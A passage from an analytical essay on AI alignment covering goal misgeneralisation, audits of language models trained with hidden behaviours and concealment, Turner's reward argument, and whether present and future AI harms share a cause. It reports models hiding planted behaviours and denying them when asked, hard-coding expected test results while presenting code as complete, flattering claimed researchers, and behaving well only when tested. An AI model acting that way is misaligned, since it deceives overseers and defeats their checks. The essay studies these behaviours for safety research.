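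The researchers had also examined a component that seemed likely to reveal the agent's goal. Their training method uses an actor to choose moves and a critic to estimate how much reward is on the way. The critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, whether or not a coin was visible, and they peaked just before the wall. Anyone who inferred the agent's goal from the critic would have wrongly predicted that the agent would stop there. So an inspector can read a component correctly and still be wrong about what the whole system will do.

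The agent ran past the coin because of the ambiguous training levels and the network's inductive biases, and it would have done so even if anyone could have read its parameters. But if the parameters had been readable, the researchers could have seen the wrong goal before the test and added a few randomly placed coins to the training levels. When a system is opaque, they can find the mismatch only in a situation where the two goals lead to different behavior, and someone has to either think of that situation in advance or wait for it to happen.

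Shah and colleagues describe a simulated world in which a fault in an agent's learned goal does serious harm if it is discovered late. The agent earned reward by chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more of them were standing, and it kept learning as it acted. At first it chopped so poorly that getting better at chopping raised its reward. Then it became good enough to cut down nearly every tree, and it earned almost no reward for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. In a version where a cleared forest never grew back, the agent still cut down every tree, and further learning could not bring them back. The agent's rising reward had given no sign of the fault, which appeared only once it was skilled enough to clear the forest.

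### How far inspection gets now

Researchers can measure how well people can inspect these systems by giving one a hidden objective or behavior and asking others to find it. Marks and colleagues did this in 2025 with a language model that had a hidden objective of reward hacking. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams that audited the model found the objective. In another 2025 exercise, access to a model's outputs alone was not enough for teams to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests. Human audits are hard to repeat because an auditor who has learned the answer cannot be tested on the same model again.

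Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human auditors with a program and built many more models to audit. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version subtly favoured Russia's geopolitical interests when it discussed policy. Another, given an unsolvable programming task, wrote the expected test results into its code and presented the code as a complete solution. Some versions learned from sample conversations that showed the behaviour, and others from 40,000 invented documents that described it.

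At this stage the models often confessed when asked directly, which would have made the audits too easy. The researchers collected the prompts that drew confessions and trained the models to give innocent answers to them. They used two versions of this training, and the stricter one also penalised the original confessions. Combining 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of training concealment produced 56 models.

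The auditor, Anthropic's language model Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each target model over many turns and then made ten guesses about its planted behaviour. It succeeded if any guess matched. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times on each model with each set of tools.

| What the auditor could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation, and raw text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
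| Conversation, and turns the model wrote in the user's place | 53.2% |
| Conversation, and openings the model had to begin its answer with | 51.6% |
| Conversation, and reports from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Conversation, and a change to the model's internals meant to make it honest | 22.3% |

In the three most successful set-ups, a helper model wrote many different prompts for the auditor. When the auditor had to write its own, the same three techniques did no better than ordinary conversation. The auditor never gave the target raw text to continue in two thirds of the runs where it could have.

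None of the three looks inside the network. Interpretability tools do, but their results were mixed. One such tool, the sparse autoencoder, breaks the numbers passing through a network into features that people can label. On models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the milder concealment training, five interpretability tools raised the auditor's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stricter concealment training, the auditor did slightly worse with the tools than without them.

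In one of the successes, the model had been trained to be sceptical of AI regulation. Using ordinary questioning, the auditor found this behaviour in only 1 run out of 16. With features from a sparse autoencoder that pointed to regulation and criticism of government, the auditor knew what to ask about and found it in 8. Prompting techniques did better still, with up to 15.

For the model that faked its programming results, the autoencoder picked out features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was close to the answer. The auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles and code and missed it. A tool can therefore produce the right evidence without leading the auditor to the answer, because the auditor still has to form the right hypothesis from it.

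The auditor's success depended as much on how a model was trained as on the tools. Averaged over tools, the auditor succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents and had the milder concealment training, and 22.2% on the hardest group, which had learned from sample conversations and had the stricter training. In the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues say that nobody knows which group most resembles the models developers will need to audit.

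The figures could understate or overstate how well auditing would work in practice. Haiku is one of Anthropic's smaller models, and a stronger auditor might do much better with the same tools. But the auditor knew there was something to find and had ten guesses, while developers checking a new model don't know whether there is anything to find. The behaviours also came from narrow extra training, which earlier research found leaves traces that are easy to read. A fault that emerged gradually throughout training might be harder to spot.

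Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, which is easier to read than their internals. But in September 2026 OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in how well the reasoning of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, could be monitored, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

Inspection has advanced since CoinRun, and researchers can now use it to find some hidden behaviours in large language models. They cannot yet use it to determine what a model will do in situations nobody has tried. It is therefore too strong to say that we "cannot see inside" current systems, though we still cannot do so reliably.

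### The objection that trained systems have no objectives

All of this assumes that there is a learned goal to look for. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, attacks one common version of the assumption, that a system trained by reinforcement learning will come to seek reward. His argument starts from what reward does in training. In the simplest version of the methods he discusses, the update after an action is

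θ becomes θ + η · r · ∇ log π(a | s),

where π(a | s) is the probability that the system takes action a in situation s, r is the reward that followed, and η is the step size as before. The reward determines how much more likely the action becomes in similar situations. It shapes the system from outside, and nothing in the formula requires the system to represent reward, let alone pursue it.

Turner gives the example of a robot that learns to put rubbish in a bin while a person presses a button to reward each success. Each press strengthens whatever led to the success, such as recognising rubbish and picking it up. If the robot later works out that the button causes the rewards, Turner sees no reason for it to seize the button, because it has never acted for the sake of the button. A clever robot might even avoid pressing it, since that would train it to press buttons and stop tidying up.

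Turner argues that selecting for systems that get a lot of reward need not produce systems that want reward, because training selects just as strongly for seeking anything that always comes with reward. For example, if an agent gets reward only at a goal that is also the only red object in sight, training favours seeking the goal and seeking red things as much as seeking reward. He adds that evolution selected organisms for passing on their genes but did not produce organisms that care mainly about doing so.

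The agent that followed the wrong bot past the coloured spheres fits Turner's account rather well. Its input included its recent reward, so it could have inferred from the falling score that it should stop following, but it continued. One small agent is weak evidence for a general thesis, but a system that sought reward itself should have stopped.

Turner limits his claim in ways that matter for current models. It covers only a family of methods in which the system learns which actions to take without planning through a model of the world. He also says he had not analysed language models that developers first train on text and then train with reinforcement learning. The text includes a great deal about reward, so reinforcement learning could strengthen reasoning about reward from the start. He doesn't rule out machines that care about reward for its own sake, since some people do.

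If Turner is right, the framing can no longer assume that a machine pursues whatever formula its makers wrote down. The previous section's mathematical results on full optimisation would then describe the highest-scoring policy, but trained systems need not be trying to find it. A bad reward can still do damage by strengthening the wrong behaviour. When a coding model gets a high score by writing the expected test results into its program, training makes it more likely to do so again, whether or not the model represents the score.

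Turner's robot still has something like a goal, which is to get rubbish into the bin. On a more radical view, a language model has no stable goal, only a bundle of habits that each appear in some contexts and not in others. Some of the audited models seem to fit this view. One gave only positive feedback to people who claimed to be Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally. Those that had learned from invented documents showed their behaviour when a prompt gave them the name of the fictional model described in the documents. Researchers produced these habits on purpose, so they show that a model can be like this, but not that most are.

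Answering the radical view would require finding goals inside the network. Ngo and colleagues say a system has an internally represented goal if it represents outcomes its behaviour could affect, represents predictions about which plans lead to which outcomes, and consistently uses both to choose actions it predicts will bring about some favoured outcomes. They cite research that found traces of implicit planning in some networks, and human chess concepts inside AlphaZero, a program that taught itself the game. But they say it is an open question how far existing networks have such goals. They assume more capable systems will have them, because planning is an efficient way to do many useful tasks. That prediction is reasonable, but in 2022 it had not been confirmed.

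### Goals defined by behaviour

The usual reply to both versions of the objection is that "goal" need not refer to anything inside the machine. Shah and colleagues call a system's behaviour consistent with a goal in some setting if the system performs the corresponding task well there without further training. Their definition requires no internal representation or desire, so a bundle of habits can meet it as easily as a planner can. The CoinRun agent has the goal of reaching the end of the level because it reliably and skilfully gets there.

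A definition this loose could cover everything. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a bottle cap, which people designed to keep water in a bottle. The cap does this reliably, but it isn't trying to do anything. We could always say its goal is to behave exactly as a bottle cap does, but we would learn nothing from saying so.

Langosco and colleagues propose excluding such cases by comparing how probable a system's path would be if it were pursuing a goal with how probable it would be if it followed a fixed rule without one. In a small grid, the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that a system was goal-directed when it reliably went to where the target used to be, and about 0.07 when it had memorised a single route and moved at random elsewhere. The method needs a list of possible goals and a prior probability for each, and Langosco and colleagues say the computation soon becomes impossible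 in large environments, so nobody could apply it to a chat model as it stands.

So the framing can survive the objection, but it has to give up the claim that knowing a system's goal is enough to predict what the system will do in a new setting, which is what matters for safety. A behavioural goal only summarises what the system has done in the settings people have tried. Several goals usually fit the same behaviour, as running right and running to the wall did until the agent met a wall it could pass through.

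The claim about opacity also depends on what a goal is. Opacity can hide a goal that exists inside the network, though a good enough tool could in principle find it. But if a goal is only a pattern in behaviour, there may be no hidden goal to find, and people instead cannot see how the system will behave where they haven't tested it. This weaker claim is still worrying, and it fits the audits well, since they looked for behaviours. But it also means better interpretability tools would help less, because reading every feature in a network that has only learned habits would not reveal a purpose that ties them together.

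Attributing only habits to a system, rather than goals, mainly limits what can be argued about systems that do not exist yet. Hubinger and colleagues expect a system that searches for ways to achieve its goal to keep pursuing that goal in unfamiliar situations, because it uses the goal to compute its actions. There is no similar reason to expect a habit to carry over, and a model that flatters one company's researchers may not flatter anyone else. Ngo and colleagues say they are mainly concerned about misbehaviour that is consistent across a wide range of situations, and they refer to internal goals because they know of no good way to define such consistency in terms of behaviour alone. Habits are enough to describe a system that does something harmful and unintended today. Arguing that a more capable system would pursue a wrong goal in new circumstances, and perhaps resist correction, requires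 evidence that its behaviour would be consistent in those circumstances.

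## The argument that near-term and long-term safety are one problem

A social media feed that spreads false posts to win clicks does harm now. A machine far more capable than its makers, which they can no longer correct, is a danger that may or may not arrive. Anyone who treats the two as one problem needs an argument that gets from the feed to the machine. Writers who hold this view rarely set the argument out in steps, so any stepwise version is a reconstruction. It goes roughly like this:

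1. Developers train present systems on objectives that only approximate what people want.
2. People cannot reliably read off what a system has come to pursue.
3. Important present harms arise in this way.
4. The same failure persists as systems become more capable.
5. Work on the failure now carries over to stronger systems.

If all this is true, people who worry about present harms and people who worry about future ones can use the same framing.

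Premise 1 leaves out systems that learn the wrong goal from a correct objective, as the CoinRun agent did, so the argument has to cover these as well as systems with wrong objectives. Premise 3 needs harms that people worry about, because a few odd cases in video games would give someone who works on unfair bail decisions no reason to share a framing with someone who works on superintelligence. Premise 4, a prediction about machines, could be true even if premise 5, a prediction about research, is false, because the failure could persist while the methods that fix it today stop working.

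### What "one problem" could mean

The conclusion is vague, because near-term and long-term safety could be one problem in a weak sense or in much stronger ones.

| Claim | What it says | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| One description | The same account fits present harms and feared future ones | Premises 1 to 3, and a feared future that fits the account |
| One cause | The same process produces both | Premises 1 to 4 |
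| One remedy | The same work reduces both | Premise 5, which the other four support but do not prove |

Bostrom and Russell describe the feared future as one in which a machine pursues an objective its makers did not really want. That future fits the shared description whether or not it ever happens, so a person who thinks superintelligence is impossible could still accept the description.

The same description can apply to near-term and long-term problems that have little in common. Conn (2016), in *Transcript*, recalls White House meetings at which researchers insisted on discussing only short-term issues, then talked about control, transparency and bias, which Conn thought mattered for advanced AI too. But "transparency" can mean telling a defendant how a court's software scored him, or finding out whether a machine is hiding its plans, and these might share little except the word. A description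 can also be accurate but omit what people object to most. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, think it euphemistic to call a biased decision about someone's job, credit or criminal record a mere "misalignment".

The claim that near-term and long-term harms share a cause is stronger than the claim that they fit the same loose description. The CoinRun agent and the click-maximising feed both did something people did not want, but only the feed had the wrong reward. If harmful feeds come from badly chosen rewards, and a future catastrophe came from a goal nobody had rewarded, the two would fit that description but have different causes.

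Even a shared cause doesn't guarantee a shared remedy. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, imagine a robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room. It will probably knock over a vase in its way, because the reward ignores vases. The designers could add a penalty for breaking the vase, but they cannot list everything else the robot might damage. So they might penalise any change to the room:

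reward = reward for moving the box − λ · d(sₜ, s₀),

where s₀ is the state of the room at the start, sₜ its state now, d a measure of how different they are, and λ the weight of the penalty. Amodei and colleagues point out that this robot would also resist changes made by anyone else. In a small robot that is a nuisance, since it might put back a chair that somebody had just moved. A system that could run a power grid might stop people from changing anything. Both systems have the same fault, an objective that leaves things out, but this repair is tolerable only in the weak one.

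One remedy can also work on problems with different causes. An auditor with good access to a lender's model might find that it repeats the discrimination in its training data, and the same kind of access to a chat model might help the auditor find a hidden goal.

### Who holds which version

Russell blames the same cause, the standard model of fixed objectives, for how social media feeds behave now and for how a superintelligent machine might behave. His remedy, a machine that is uncertain about its objective, would replace that model, so he needs premise 5 less than someone who hopes to learn from repairing existing systems. He doesn't claim that every present harm has this cause, since he treats surveillance and autonomous weapons as misuse.

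Amodei and colleagues wanted to turn the public discussion of AI accidents into problems that machine-learning researchers could study experimentally. They define an accident as unintended and harmful behaviour caused by a wrong objective function, carelessness about the learning process, or some other error in how people built the system. They sort accidents by where the process went wrong, and use an imaginary office-cleaning robot as an example.

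| What goes wrong | Research problem | What the robot might do |
|---|---|---|
| The objective is wrong | Negative side effects | Knock over a vase to clean faster |
| The objective is wrong | Reward hacking | Switch off its vision so that it sees no mess |
| Checking the right objective often costs too much | Scalable oversight | Throw away a phone because it cannot ask about every object |
| The objective is right but learning goes badly | Safe exploration | Try a wet mop on an electrical outlet |
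| The objective is right but learning goes badly | Distributional shift | Clean a factory floor with methods that were safe only in an office |

Only side effects and reward hacking come from a wrong objective, so even one robot's accidents do not all have the same cause.

Amodei and colleagues thought that talk of superintelligence tended to become speculative and imprecise, and that it was usually more productive to work on practical problems with modern methods. They also expected those problems to matter more as capabilities advanced, which is a version of premise 4, because side effects are more likely in a complicated environment, an agent may need some sophistication to hack its reward dangerously, and a system that acts directly on the world can do harm that people cannot necessarily correct. A speech recogniser that only passes its output to a person can do much less harm.

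"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" supports work on privacy, security, fairness, economics and policy, but treats it as separate from the study of accidents. Its argument therefore connects accidents in weak systems to accidents in strong ones, but not near-term and long-term safety as a whole.

In the conversation that Conn published, Amodei said that researchers should "for now" stick to the kind of systems people have already built, and that this would leave them better equipped if the future scenarios came up. This is a modest form of premise 5. *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017) summarises his related view that the research most valuable for AI safety also has substantial value for solving today's problems. That is the converse claim, so even if it is true, a great deal of research that is useful today could do nothing for long-term safety.

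In 2023, the philosopher Leonard Dung argued from misalignment in current systems to risk from future ones. This inference depends mostly on premise 4.

### Acemoglu and Alexander

In the Washington Post article *The AI we should fear is already here*, the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu (2021) argued that people should fear what AI is now, not what it might become. He wrote that employers were using it to replace and monitor workers, that China was using it to watch the Uyghurs, that American courts were using it in bail and sentencing decisions, and that it was warping public discussion on social media.

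Acemoglu thought AI's most ominous effect might be on work. His research with three colleagues had found that firms which increased their adoption of AI by 1% reduced their hiring by about 1%. Some economists replied that automation raises productivity, which creates demand for labour elsewhere. Acemoglu answered that the AI of the time was too poor at its tasks to raise productivity much, so workers would lose their jobs without the usual rise in demand elsewhere. He wanted society and government to oversee how people use the technology, and he ended by urging readers to "stop worrying about evil super-intelligence".

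Few of these harms are failures of control. Software may do exactly what an employer wants when it replaces staff, or what a government wants when it tracks a minority. Acemoglu (2021) argues in *Harms of AI* that the harms come from people using and developing AI to empower corporations and governments against workers and citizens, not from the nature of the technology. If so, premise 3 fails for most of the harms he cares about. He also concedes that there was no conclusive evidence that the harms were imminent or substantial, and recommends understanding them before they become hard to reverse. People who worry about superintelligence give much the same reason for starting work early.

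Scott Alexander replied that month on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, in *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?* He mainly objected that the article listed present harms and concluded that people should stop worrying about later ones, without giving any argument against future danger. He compared this to claiming that wildfires today show climate change cannot cause famine by 2100. Alexander also doubted the evidence on jobs, because the hiring study had found no discernible relationship between exposure to AI and employment or wages across whole occupations or industries.

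He then argued that the two concerns should be joined, because controlling weak AI systems matters in its own right and is also a "trial run" for controlling stronger ones. For example, interpretability research could help people see how a parole algorithm reaches its decisions, and later whether a much more capable system is concealing its real goals.

But in the same post Alexander argued that superintelligence is a fundamentally different worry. Any general technology makes wrongdoing more efficient, as electricity does when it powers a police state's fences and cameras. But superintelligence, he argued, would create "an entirely new class of actor", with ethics that people only partly control. He thought this difference made it fair for some people to worry about superintelligence separately.

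These two claims are in tension. If technology "misusing itself" is a novel problem, as Alexander put it, it's unclear what today's systems give researchers to practise on. But he was contrasting superintelligence with tools in bad hands, and a weak system that pursues the wrong objective is already a little different from such a tool. Practice on present failures of control might therefore carry over even if practice on surveillance and other misuse did not. On this reading, Alexander can still describe present problems as a trial run, but only for some of the harms on Acemoglu's list.

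The next day Alexander considered a defence of Acemoglu that readers had suggested, which was that the public may have limited interest in AI and superintelligence may use it up. Astral Codex Ten's *When Does Worrying About Things Trade Off Against Worrying About Other Things?* replies that nobody tells people to stop worrying about nuclear war because there is a civil war in Ethiopia. It adds that related causes often help each other, as when concern about police brutality increases concern about faked evidence. Alexander also said that the donors who funded long-term AI research would otherwise have spent the money on pandemics or nuclear war, not on algorithmic bias.

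His claim about donors does not settle whether near-term and long-term safety compete for attention. A legislature has a limited number of days for AI bills, whoever funds the research. Bristow and colleagues report that critics of the long-term camp worry that regulators and academics, as well as funders, give long-term risks disproportionate attention, though people in that camp dispute this.

### Whether early lessons transfer

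Alexander's commenters challenged the trial run more strongly than Acemoglu had. Alexander published some of their objections, with his answers, in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI*.

Eugene Norman rejected the comparison with climate change, arguing that warming now and in 2100 are stages of the same process, while nothing guarantees that narrow AI leads to superintelligence. Alexander answered by distinguishing a trained program from the procedure used to train it. A program that has learned to play Go will never do anything else, but the learning procedure behind AlphaZero also produced programs that mastered chess and shogi, and researchers keep making such procedures more general.

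This answer supports premise 4 but weakens the parole example. Alexander invented an extreme parole formula, c² + 2a + 99999b, where c is the heinousness of the crime, a the offender's age and b whether the offender is black. He agreed that no formula like this will become superintelligent. Its flaw is also obvious without interpretability research. A score simple enough to work out by hand can be grossly unjust and still offer no practice in controlling a learning system. So the systems that cause the most important present harms may not be the ones researchers can learn most from about future systems, and the argument needs the two groups to overlap.

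A commenter called Souf saw a tension in the original post and asked how existing lines of progress could produce something as novel as a new class of actor. Alexander thought the path was fairly straight, because human brains look much like larger versions of rat brains, and combining a general learner with a lot of training data had already worked for writing, music, pictures and games. The exception was human motivation and attention, which confused him and which he thought were most likely to require a real change of paradigm. This exception was awkward for his argument in 2021, since motivation is a large part of what would make a machine an actor.

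Others argued by analogy. Dionysus imagined an engineer in Constantinople in 1400 who sees that gunpowder is getting stronger, correctly predicts weapons that can destroy cities, and sets up a Gunpowder Safety Committee. The committee can do nothing useful about nuclear war, because nobody will discover uranium for centuries. Deiseach compared present AI to a Stone Age pile of rocks, whose builder learns almost nothing from it about skyscrapers, because those depend on steel. Both commenters accept that the distant problem may be real but deny that early work helps with it, so they dispute premise 5.

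Alexander replied that whoever makes an analogy builds the answer into it. Byzantines who ignored fireworks and prepared for Ottoman cannons, for example, would have been right to look ahead. His objection is fair, but it applies to the trial-run argument as much as to the critics. Choosing between the cannon and bomb analogies requires knowing whether stronger systems will work on the same principles as present ones.

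Lizard Man raised the most useful objection, which was that he thought lessons transfer in only one direction. Fixing today's problems will teach people something about the long-term threat, if there is one, but work on the long-term threat may not help with today's problems. Alexander mostly agreed, but he didn't think people could wait until the long-term threat arrived to work on it. He gave the example of a system that learned to recognise when it was being tested, behaved well during the test, and went back to its faults afterwards. He would rather study that behaviour in a toy system now than in an important one that can "poke back".

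This changes premise 5. On this account, the work that carries over is done on small systems that researchers choose or build because they already show a failure expected later. These systems may do no harm now. The premise is more plausible in this form, although lessons from a system that cannot resist correction may not hold for one that can. But it gives people who care about present harms less reason to join in.

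### Four distinctions inside "near-term" and "long-term"

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, think that the two labels run together at least four things on which researchers differ:

- capabilities: whether to study current systems or much more advanced ones
- impacts: whether to study immediate effects on society or effects far in the future
- certainty: whether to study well-understood problems or speculative ones
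- extremity: whether to study problems of every size or give priority to the very large ones

Each distinction is a matter of degree, and a researcher can be at one end of one scale and the opposite end of another. Current systems, for instance, can have very long-term effects. Prunkl and Whittlestone ask whether injustices that today's algorithms perpetuate could lead to irreversible inequality, and how applications that depend on personal data are changing what people expect of privacy. The University of Cambridge's *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond 'near-term' and 'long-term'* warns that bias, unemployment and the concentration of power in technology companies could together lock in more extreme global inequality.

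The argument for one problem does not cover these cases, because premise 4 is about what happens to a failure as machines become more capable. Inequality could become permanent even if no machine improves. It would then be a long-term danger from near-term technology, and the people working on it would fit neither camp.

People could accept all five premises and still disagree about what to work on, because they weigh certainty and extremity differently. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher, compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, because he saw no way to work productively on either. Open Philanthropy, a funder, said that other things being equal, it was more interested in developments that would affect more people more deeply. Some people also think we owe more to those alive today, or to the worst off, and no discovery about learned goals would change their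 minds.

People misunderstand each other when they miss these differences. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni argued against Bostrom by citing a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not depend on superhuman AI arriving soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the two sides actually disagreed about how important and feasible it was to work on the risk already.

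### Agreement on policy without one problem

Several writers have tried to bring the camps together without showing that their problems are the same. Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, calls the camps presentists and futurists. In *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2018) proposes dividing people instead into "societalists", who want AI to benefit society, and "intellectualists", who pursue it for its own sake. Presentists and futurists could be allies as societalists while still disagreeing about which effects matter most.

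Baum suggests three things that people focused on near-term AI and people focused on long-term AI could do together. First, they could make it normal for AI researchers to care about the effects of their work, a norm that could last until today's long-term systems become near-term ones. Second, they could support technical research that is useful at any level of capability, for which Baum cites Amodei and colleagues. Third, they could bring people who understand AI into government, where experience with present systems would prepare officials for later ones. Only the technical research depends on near-term and long-term systems failing in similar ways. An official with experience of self-driving cars could be useful in a later crisis with a different cause.

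In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) also call the divide a mistake. They argue that the research directions, policies and collaborations people choose now could significantly affect long-term outcomes, and that people focused on the short term could use the long-term camp's forecasting and contingency planning. Present choices can shape long-term outcomes even if present and future harms have nothing else in common.

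Stix and Maas (2021) rely least on a common theory. *Bridging the gap* borrows the legal idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people settle on a result while disagreeing about the principles behind it. One legislator might want independent audits of AI systems because lenders discriminate, and another because a future system could hide its goals. Both can vote for the audits without having to accept premise 4.

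Agreement of this kind is already fairly common. Bristow and colleagues trace much of the disagreement between the camps to their estimates of how likely people are to lose control of AI, and to a difference in values. One camp takes future generations into account, while the other attends first to the people who bear the heaviest burdens now. Yet Bristow and colleagues find that both camps support many of the same policy proposals and worry about competitive pressure, weak accountability and design faults that will be hard to reverse.

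The reasons still matter when a proposal makes them explicit. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Researchers who worked on present harms criticised it for giving too much attention to speculative risks. The reasons also matter when a policy needs details. The two legislators can pass a law requiring audits, but someone must then decide whether the auditor spends her time comparing loan decisions across groups or testing whether a model behaves differently when it appears to be unobserved.

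## Which present-day harms fit the description

The argument for one shared framing needs some important present harms to come from systems that pursue a wrong objective while nobody notices. Many harms involve AI without fitting that description, and four questions help to sort them:

1. Was the system optimising an objective?
2. Did the objective differ from what the people responsible for the system wanted?
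3. Did opacity delay the discovery of the fault?
4. Would a better objective have prevented the harm?

A harm fits the description completely if the answer to every question is yes. The last question, whether the wrong objective caused the harm, is needed because nearly all objectives are slightly wrong, so a system can have a wrong objective and still do harm for some other reason.

### A health algorithm that predicted costs

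American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex health needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use commercial software to decide who needs one most. By industry estimates, software of this kind scores roughly 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined a widely used example and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score.

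According to the full article, reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's course reader *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, the algorithm used a year of a patient's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs but not race, to predict what the patient's care would cost the next year. The health system automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

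Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores with the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients made up 17.7% of those the algorithm put forward automatically. The researchers then simulated removing the disparity by replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until patients at the margin were equally ill. In the simulation, the Black share rose to 46.5%.

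The algorithm was good at predicting costs, the task its makers had given it. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients later cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059, so a given score meant about the same cost for either group. But Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so even a perfect prediction of costs would have underestimated how ill Black patients were. The article suggests several reasons for the difference in costs, including trouble getting to a clinic or away from work, discrimination, and distrust of the health system.

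The researchers then trained three new predictors on the hospital's data, changing only the label, the quantity a predictor learns to predict. They looked at the patients each predictor placed in its top 3%.

| Label | Share of all costs in the top group | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top group | Black patients in the top group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
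| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Training on chronic conditions instead of costs nearly doubled the share of Black patients, at some loss in finding the most expensive ones.

The manufacturer repeated the original analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the result. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The researchers and the manufacturer then replaced the cost label with an index that combined health and cost, while keeping the same inputs and training process. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

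Three of the four answers are clear enough. The algorithm was optimising its predictions of cost, its stated purpose was to find people with complex health needs, and a better label removed most of the disparity. (The programmes exist partly to save money, so cost was not an absurd choice.)

The algorithm is a weaker example of opacity. Its manufacturer knew that it predicted costs, and anyone who had the scores and the health records could have found the disparity. Outsiders rarely get either, because companies keep such algorithms secret. The usual measures of accuracy also looked fine, and nobody had compared the scores with the records. Secrecy and the lack of this comparison delayed the discovery. The complexity of the learned system had little to do with it, since a short formula fitted to costs would have had the same bias.

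Some writers would not call this misalignment. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reserves that word for systems that knowingly act against their developers' intent, and classifies unintended harm from well-meaning development as an accident. A cost predictor has no knowledge of its developers' intent, so it doesn't meet this definition. The shared framing can include it only by using a broader definition, under which the predictor has little in common with a scheming superintelligence besides a wrong objective.

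### Engagement feeds and what people want

Russell's main example, the social media feed, is harder to judge because it involves two claims. The stronger one is that a feed learns to change people's preferences so that their clicks become easier to predict. The weaker one is that the posts people engage with differ from those they would say they want.

Whether a feed has any incentive to change people depends on what it maximises. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, report that in April 2023 Twitter's ranking used predictions of ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or lingering on it for at least two minutes. A simple ranker of this type shows user u the post a with the highest

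E[engagement now | u, a],

where E means the expected amount. It gets no credit if the post makes u more predictable tomorrow. A system that looks further ahead would maximise

E[engagement now | u, a] + γ · E[engagement later | u′],

where u′ is the user after seeing the post and γ, as before, sets how much later rewards count. Only this second system gains by steering u towards a more profitable u′. The simple ranker might still change people, but as a side effect that its training does not reward.

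*On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner* (2020) makes a related distinction between "strategic" and "agnostic" learners. It claims to prove that the overwhelming majority of deployed systems are agnostic and therefore safe. "Safe" here can only mean safe from one kind of failure, since the health algorithm did harm without being strategic, and the paper itself warns that today's technology can endanger society.

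Companies also compare whole ranking algorithms in experiments and keep the ones that bring users back. That process could favour a ranker that happens to change people, even if no ranker plans to. This is a reason to take the strong claim seriously, though it's an inference from incentives.

Testing the claim directly requires following people over time under different rankings. Milli and colleagues describe such an experiment on Facebook and Instagram, in which Guess and colleagues (2023) found no significant effect on how users felt about political opponents between two weeks and three months after the start. On YouTube, later studies found that viewers often reached extremist videos through subscriptions and links from other sites, whereas many people had suspected that recommendations led them there step by step.

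These null results are evidence against large, quick changes in political attitudes, but weaker evidence against changes in other preferences or changes that take years. The experiments also can't detect what happens when a ranking algorithm changes what everyone posts, because people in both groups then read posts written for the algorithm. Russell's strong claim remains unproven, and the best evidence in Milli and colleagues' account is somewhat against it.

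There is better evidence for the weaker claim. In February 2023, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order. The table gives the difference in ratings between the ranked and chronological tweets in standard deviations, a measure of how widely ratings normally vary. By the usual rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

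| What participants rated | Ranked minus chronological |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the reader's or another political out-group | +0.24 |
| The reader's view of the opposing side afterwards | −0.17 |
| Whether the reader wants to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Whether the reader wants to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

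Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the ranked feed. For political tweets, then, ranking increased engagement even though people said they liked the selection less. They liked the ranked selection of tweets overall slightly more.

But the loss from misspecification is the gap between a feed and the best feed available, and a feed that beats a chronological list can still be much worse than the best. Milli and colleagues approximated a better feed by picking, from each person's roughly twenty tweets, the ten that the person most wanted to see. This selection was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than Twitter's, mostly because it dropped tweets from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common, and readers' views of their opponents were not significantly better than with Twitter's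 ranking.

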